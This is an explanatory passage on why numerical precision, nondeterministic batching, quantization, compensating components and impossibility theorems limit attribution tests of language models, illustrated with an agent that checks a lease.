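Computers calculate with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If a token's attention score is 20 below that of a token with a weight near 1, its weight is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. Adding that to 1 gives exactly 1, so the contribution is lost. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding anything below about 0.004 to 1 has no effect.

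Rounding can make a token's influence exactly zero, but a tester can't infer this from one tiny attention weight. The weight multiplies a vector that may contain large numbers, so the product may not be small enough to be lost to rounding. Even if it is, the token may still affect the output through a higher weight from another head or in another layer.

A counting argument shows that the theorem can't hold exactly for long texts on a real computer. The final vector of Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 2¹⁷, so there are about 2¹⁷ⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more texts than vectors, so some texts must share one. Nearly all possible texts of that length are random strings that nobody would write, so this doesn't mean that two real leases would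 share a vector.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar argument to limit what a model can write. If the model can't distinguish numbers less than ε apart, a prompt of m vectors can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(d × m)

different outputs, where d is the number of entries in each vector and r is the maximum length of a vector. The exponent contains m, so a longer prompt allows longer outputs, but for any fixed prompt length there are texts that the model can't produce. This gives one explanation of why models fail to copy very long sequences exactly. In experiments, the limit came within a factor of ten of what real models achieved.

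*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions among prompts from a collection of 100,000 reviews and web texts, either at the models' normal precision or with the vectors rounded to 8 bits. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B's vectors to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights instead of its vectors. Rounding can't make two vectors identical if it moves each of them by less than half the distance between them.

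Von Strauss also found that, in the hardest cases, each changed token moved the final vector less in longer texts. The longest text had only 512 tokens, so the size of this effect on a forty-page lease is unknown.

### Nearly identical vectors

Different inputs are most likely to become indistinguishable when the text is repetitive. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over 50 ones followed by a zero. The average of the digits is 50/51, or 0.9804. With 51 ones, it is 51/52, or 0.9808. In bf16, both round to 0.9805, so this head's output is the same for both inputs.

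Barbero and colleagues call the general problem representational collapse. They prove that if two texts are identical except that one repeats the last token, their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. The proof assumes that the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the vectors for rows of ones that differed by a single digit were nearly equal at the limits of machine precision after about 50 digits. In a related failure, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at a length of about 300 when asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero.

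Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiments also suggest a remedy, since adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. A good test for an agent that checks contracts would be a schedule with hundreds of identical rows and one exception at the end. If the agent misses the exception, the tester can add row numbers and try again.

### Run-to-run variation as a noise floor

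Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. If 32-bit software adds sixty thousand contributions of 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1. Adding the contributions together first gives 0.00012, which is large enough to change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a smaller example with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the order of addition can change the last digits of the sum.

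The order in which the hardware adds numbers can change between two runs of the same prompt because servers process several users' requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the number of requests in a batch affects how the hardware divides up its sums. The resulting small differences pass through the model's layers and can eventually change a word. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, which names varying server load as the main reason that nearly all language model services give inconsistent results. Token probabilities can vary even when the answers are identical, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies those probabilities instead of the finished text.

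Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured this noise on Qwen3-8B, using fixed texts of 768 tokens. Changing the order of additions produced a difference of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. D(c) is also measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The tolerance of 0.1 used for a single word in the lease example is therefore probably too small for a letter of that length. When the order stayed the same, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. Software that keeps the order fixed ran at 0.55 times the normal speed.

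Even on a repeatable system, deleting a sentence shifts the later text to new positions and changes many sums. A better way to find the noise floor in the lease example is to remove twenty irrelevant sentences one at a time and record the size of D for each. If the largest is 0.04, the parking clause's score of 0.01 is within the noise, and the notice clause's 3.4 is far above it. A clause that scores within the noise may still have an influence that this test can't detect.

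Compressing a model changes its output much more than reordering its sums does. Lu and Ni found that storing Qwen3-8B's weights in 4 bits shifted its output probabilities by 29.7 nats per 256-token text. An auditor who tests a compressed copy to save memory is therefore testing a noticeably different model.

In Qwen3-8B, 16-bit arithmetic gave badly wrong gradients on a few texts, at most four of 512 in one collection. In the four texts that Lu and Ni examined closely, the error near the input was 14 to 117 times the size of the correct gradient. Using 32-bit arithmetic for the lower half of the layers typically removed about 98% of the error. OLMo-2, another open model, had no such failures. An attribution score based on gradients could therefore be reliable for hundreds of documents and meaningless for the next, so any surprising result is worth recalculating in 32 bits.

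### Components that compensate for one another

Duplicate passages and knowledge stored in the model's weights can hide the influence of a deleted passage. Similarly, the model's components can compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly made up for it.

Suppose attention head A adds 2.0 to the score for "three" and head B adds 0.2. When a researcher disables A, B's contribution rises to 1.5. The total falls from 2.2 to 1.5, so A's measured effect is 0.7, although A added 2.0 in the original run. The same can happen when a researcher removes text. Without the notice clause, the model may rely on a letter from the landlord that barely affected its original answer.

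Normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can make a deletion change the answer even when the deleted part has no direct effect on it. For example, if only the first number in the vector (3, 4) directly affects the answer, dividing by the vector's length of 5 turns that number into 0.6. Deleting the 4 reduces the length to 3, so the first number becomes 1 after normalisation, which strengthens the answer. Chlenski and colleagues found that such indirect effects were small in the models they tested.

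Results can also depend on where the software intervenes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling the same heads in GPT-2 small, one a natural but incorrect shortcut from existing code. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also shows how counting correct answers can hide an effect. The model got 0% of the arithmetic problems right, so disabling a head couldn't lower its accuracy but could still lower the log-probability of the right answer.

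### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Better arithmetic wouldn't remove every limit. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used scores can't reliably answer certain questions about a model, however precisely a computer calculates them. The theorems apply to any attribution method that is both complete and linear:

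- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline.
- It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions. If the class of models is varied enough, as neural networks easily are, a test based on scores from such methods may do no better than random guessing. This applies to questions such as whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should disregard.

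A model with one numerical input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But near x = 1, raising the input slightly raises f and lowers g, so no one could tell from the score which way the output would move. With many inputs, a method has more freedom in dividing up the total, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem remains.

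Shapley values had a similar weakness in the deletion examples, where they barely distinguished the contract sentences from the lease sentences.

The theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show that integrated gradients fail on most documents. They also don't cover leave-one-out scores or raw attention weights, which don't have to add up to the total change in the model's output. Raw attention has well-documented failures of its own, so falling outside the theorems is no reason to prefer it.

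The theorems don't apply to a test designed for one question, because it doesn't infer the model's behaviour from a general score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a precisely defined task, running the model many times can work better than complex attribution methods. For the lease, the question might be whether the date in the letter changes with the notice period. The tester changes "three months" to one, two, four and six months, runs the agent several times on each version, and checks the dates. If they match the clause each time, the agent's output depends on it over that range, whatever score an attribution method gives the word "three". The result doesn't extend to changes the tester didn't try, such as a notice period in weeks or an exception for the first year.
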